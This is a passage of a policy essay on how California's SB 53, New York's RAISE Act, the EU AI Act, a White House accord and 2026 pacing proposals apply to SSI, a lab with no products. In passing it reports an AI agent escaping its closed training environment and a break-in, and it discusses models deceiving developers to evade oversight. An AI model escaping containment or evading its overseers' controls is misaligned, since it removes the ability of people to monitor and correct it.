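Releases also give outsiders something to examine. When a large AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a "system card", a report on the model's abilities, risks and tests, though not always promptly. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. But academics, security researchers and competitors can test a released model themselves and compare the results with the company's claims. SSI has not released a model, so it has not published a system card.

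In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei gave a more hopeful account of market pressure. When a candidate joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why. Those companies, he wrote, nearly always became more interested in the practice after a few people did. He thought customers and the media sometimes had the same effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in this story, and he names no companies. If he is right, though, the strongest market pressure for safety comes from researchers choosing where to work. A lab without products faces that pressure too, as long as its recruits can find out what its practices are.

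Motives other than profit may also push labs away from caution. OpenAI's early emails suggest that fear of Google pushed its founders towards speed when there was no profit to be made. Askell and colleagues therefore seem to have been wrong to treat companies that care only about profit as a worst case. They made that assumption for the sake of argument, reasoning that other motives "will rarely push against" responsible development.

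Their paper is more useful on cooperation. It lists five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety, and a lab without products falls short on at least two of them. Trust between developers is harder to build when one of them shows its work to nobody. Companies also cooperate more readily when they have little to lose if others cheat, and SSI, though it has no customers to lose, could lose its only chance to sell anything.

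### Laws that depend on revenue or release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law most likely to affect SSI, which has its main office in Palo Alto. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. SSI hasn't disclosed whether it has passed this threshold, but it could easily afford to. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training, so 10^26 calculations would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million, or 2 percent of the lower estimate of SSI's funding.

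The most demanding duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The plan must cover internal use, including the risk that a model will evade its developer's oversight. They must also send the state a summary of how they assess the risks from internal use, normally every three months. These rules suit a lab that uses its models only internally, but investment isn't revenue, so a lab like SSI can raise billions and remain exempt.

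SSI would still have some duties if it crossed the training threshold. It couldn't make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or punish employees who warned about them. It would have to report certain accidents to the state within 15 days and publish a report when it first let outsiders use a new model. But the law sets fines, of up to $1 million per violation, only for large developers. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was injured, would be a reportable accident only if the model deceived its own developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

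New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025, the RAISE Act, that would have covered SSI because it applied to any company that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The amended version, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, replaces the spending threshold with California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, which exempts labs that spend heavily and earn nothing. It is still stricter than California's law in other ways, since it requires developers to report accidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them.

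The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its duties for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the EU market, which means first supplying it there as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the company charges. The Act doesn't cover research, testing and development before that point. An official note to the Act adds that using one's own model for purely internal processes doesn't count as placing it on the market, unless the processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. SSI could therefore build superintelligence without the Act applying to it. If it then offered its model to Europeans, it would have to comply in full. Its lack of revenue wouldn't protect it from large fines, because the maximum for such models is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

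Voluntary testing by the US government is also tied to public release. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework under which companies can submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before making them public. A lab that plans no release before superintelligence would have no reason to submit a model until the month before that release.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires of a lab with no revenue and no release |
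|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10^26 calculations; the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Accident reports, honest statements and protection for employees who give warnings, without fines |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The main duties above $500 million in revenue | None of the main duties |
| EU AI Act | When a company places a model on the EU market | Nothing until then |
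| White House testing framework (voluntary) | Up to 30 days before a public release | Nothing |

Lawmakers chose these tests partly to spare small companies and researchers from paperwork. Revenue is a fair sign of how many people a company's products could affect, but a poor one of how dangerous a model inside a lab might be. Starting in January 2027, California's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. A threshold based on compute spending, like New York's original one, would cover SSI without affecting small start-ups.

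Independence also affects whether a lab counts as large under SB 53, because the law adds up the revenue of affiliated companies. A subsidiary of Google would count. SSI refused to sell itself to Meta, which spared it pressure from an owner with products, but also the legal duties that would have come with one. Nvidia holds only a minority stake in SSI, so Nvidia's revenue presumably doesn't count.

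### The White House accord and the proposals to slow down

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026. According to Mascellino, they agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent board committee then review the results. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no limit on speed, so Gan found that it would not slow the race in his model.

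Because the accord's controls apply during training, it would suit a lab without products better than any of the laws do. Neither SSI nor the other three labs that come close to having no products (Flapping Airplanes, AMI Labs and Mirendil) have signed it. The White House may not have invited them, but SSI could adopt the same controls without an invitation, and it hasn't announced that it will.

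Several industry leaders had already called for more than audits. In September Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. He came to this view because AI was now helping to build the next generation of AI, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, because the other two steps depend on other people's agreement. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other company leaders soon supported a slowdown.

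By early September, more than a thousand researchers had signed a statement making a similar request, asking governments to coordinate a "brake pedal" for self-improving models. Parekh (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘Alien Mind’ Essay, & Asimov’s Three Laws*, names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. This appears to be the statement that Constantin dates to July and attributes to 1,134 employees of AI labs. Individual researchers at SSI could have signed it, but the company hasn't publicly endorsed the statement or any of the other proposals.

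In their November 30 proposal, Altman and Brockman want the agreed ceiling to depend on a measurement. They suggest perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a better model has a lower score. A lab can measure this without releasing anything, so the limit could apply to a secretive lab like SSI as easily as to OpenAI. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

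A limit based on perplexity might still miss the kind of AI that SSI hopes to build. The fast learner that Sutskever described to Patel might be mediocre at predicting text when it finished training, and so fall well within the limit, yet become extremely capable after a few months of work. Such a limit suits labs that all make the same kind of model, which SSI was founded to avoid doing.

In his second essay, published the same day, Amodei says he wants the law to require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and to let the government block training and internal use as well as releases. He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much better model to improve its successors. These rules would cover labs without products, which still train models and use them internally, unless lawmakers exempted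 companies with low revenue.

A waiting period would be harder on a lab with no products than on one that sells them. Anthropic could spend the 60 days selling the new model, if it was safe enough, whereas SSI could only study it. Studying it might be the best use of the time for safety, but if SSI's investors were worried about rivals, they would see a lab that had built something valuable and wasn't allowed to use it.

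### Whether the sellers have slowed down

Many people doubt that the companies mean what they say. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) points out that their heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction in 2023 and then sped up. After they endorsed pacing in September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that beat their earlier ones. On this view, outsiders should ignore the warnings and judge the companies only by what they do.

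Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings are sincere, since the leaders were giving them before they had companies to promote and researchers outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Both writers could be right, because a company that sincerely fears a catastrophe can still speed up if it expects its rivals to continue without it, as several of the formal models predict. So the releases don't reveal much about what the leaders believe, but they are fairly good evidence that fearing a catastrophe isn't enough to slow a company down.

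OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their own work since the summer. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August after the break-in, according to a report linked in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). It paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September, when an agent escaped from the closed environment where it was training. Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has brought in outside evaluators, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks.

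*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much these measures would achieve.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | Proposed for law | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research; 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all office work |
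| Waiting period of 14 days | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, if Anthropic keeps it up |
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Anthropic has announced it | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive, probably a slight underestimate |

The six-week delay achieves so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, so he considers all of these delays far too short. He would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. His group also favours a cap on the compute companies use for AI research. A cap set with the largest companies in mind might not restrict SSI at all, and would give it a chance to catch up. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone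 does their job.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody has worked out what pacing would mean in practice. Every way of doing it has flaws, so defending a particular one is much harder than expressing support for pacing. SSI's promise that safety will stay ahead of capability is just as vague, and SSI has had since June 2024 to explain it.

Even so, the best-documented cases of an AI lab delaying its own training in 2026 come from two of the largest sellers. SSI spent the same months planning to multiply its compute by ten. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because OpenAI paused only after its agents had done something alarming, and SSI may have had no such accident or may have paused without announcing it. But it is evidence that a company can pause without giving up products. Investors didn't seem to mind the delays. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit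 on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced them, although one morning's trading shows little about what shareholders would accept over a year.

Products might even make a pause easier. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends pauses by a single company in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). The company would stop its capability research and move its staff to safety work and products, then resume if its rivals didn't stop as well. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped. A lab without products could move people only to safety work, and its investors would have to pay for a pause of unknown length. It would also find it harder to prove that it had stopped, because outsiders would never have seen it working.

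### When sellers keep their best models to themselves

The difference between the two kinds of lab may soon shrink. In November 2026 Mills reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety. The sources were anonymous, and the companies haven't announced any such policy, though OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

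A company that did this would resemble SSI at the frontier and an ordinary software business everywhere else. Its strongest model would have no launch date, so nobody would have to rush its tests to meet one. But outside researchers couldn't test the model, and customers couldn't discover its faults. Meanwhile, the company would be using it for AI research, the source of the danger in Gan's model. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

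Such a company would still have two safety advantages over SSI. It would have an income even if it came second or decided to stop. It would also remain a large developer under California's law, so it would have to assess and report on the risks of internal use, while SSI could run an equally powerful model without doing so.

A company that sells its models might not be able to hold back better ones for long. The best open-weight models were about three months behind the best commercial ones in December 2026. If they kept improving at the same rate, a company that stopped releasing better models would be competing with free ones of similar quality by the spring. Open-weight developers might slow down without new commercial models to imitate, but another seller could still release a stronger model and take the company's customers. The company would then have to release its own model, accept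 falling sales or persuade its rivals to hold back too. SSI has no sales to lose, so it could leave its model unreleased whatever the others did.
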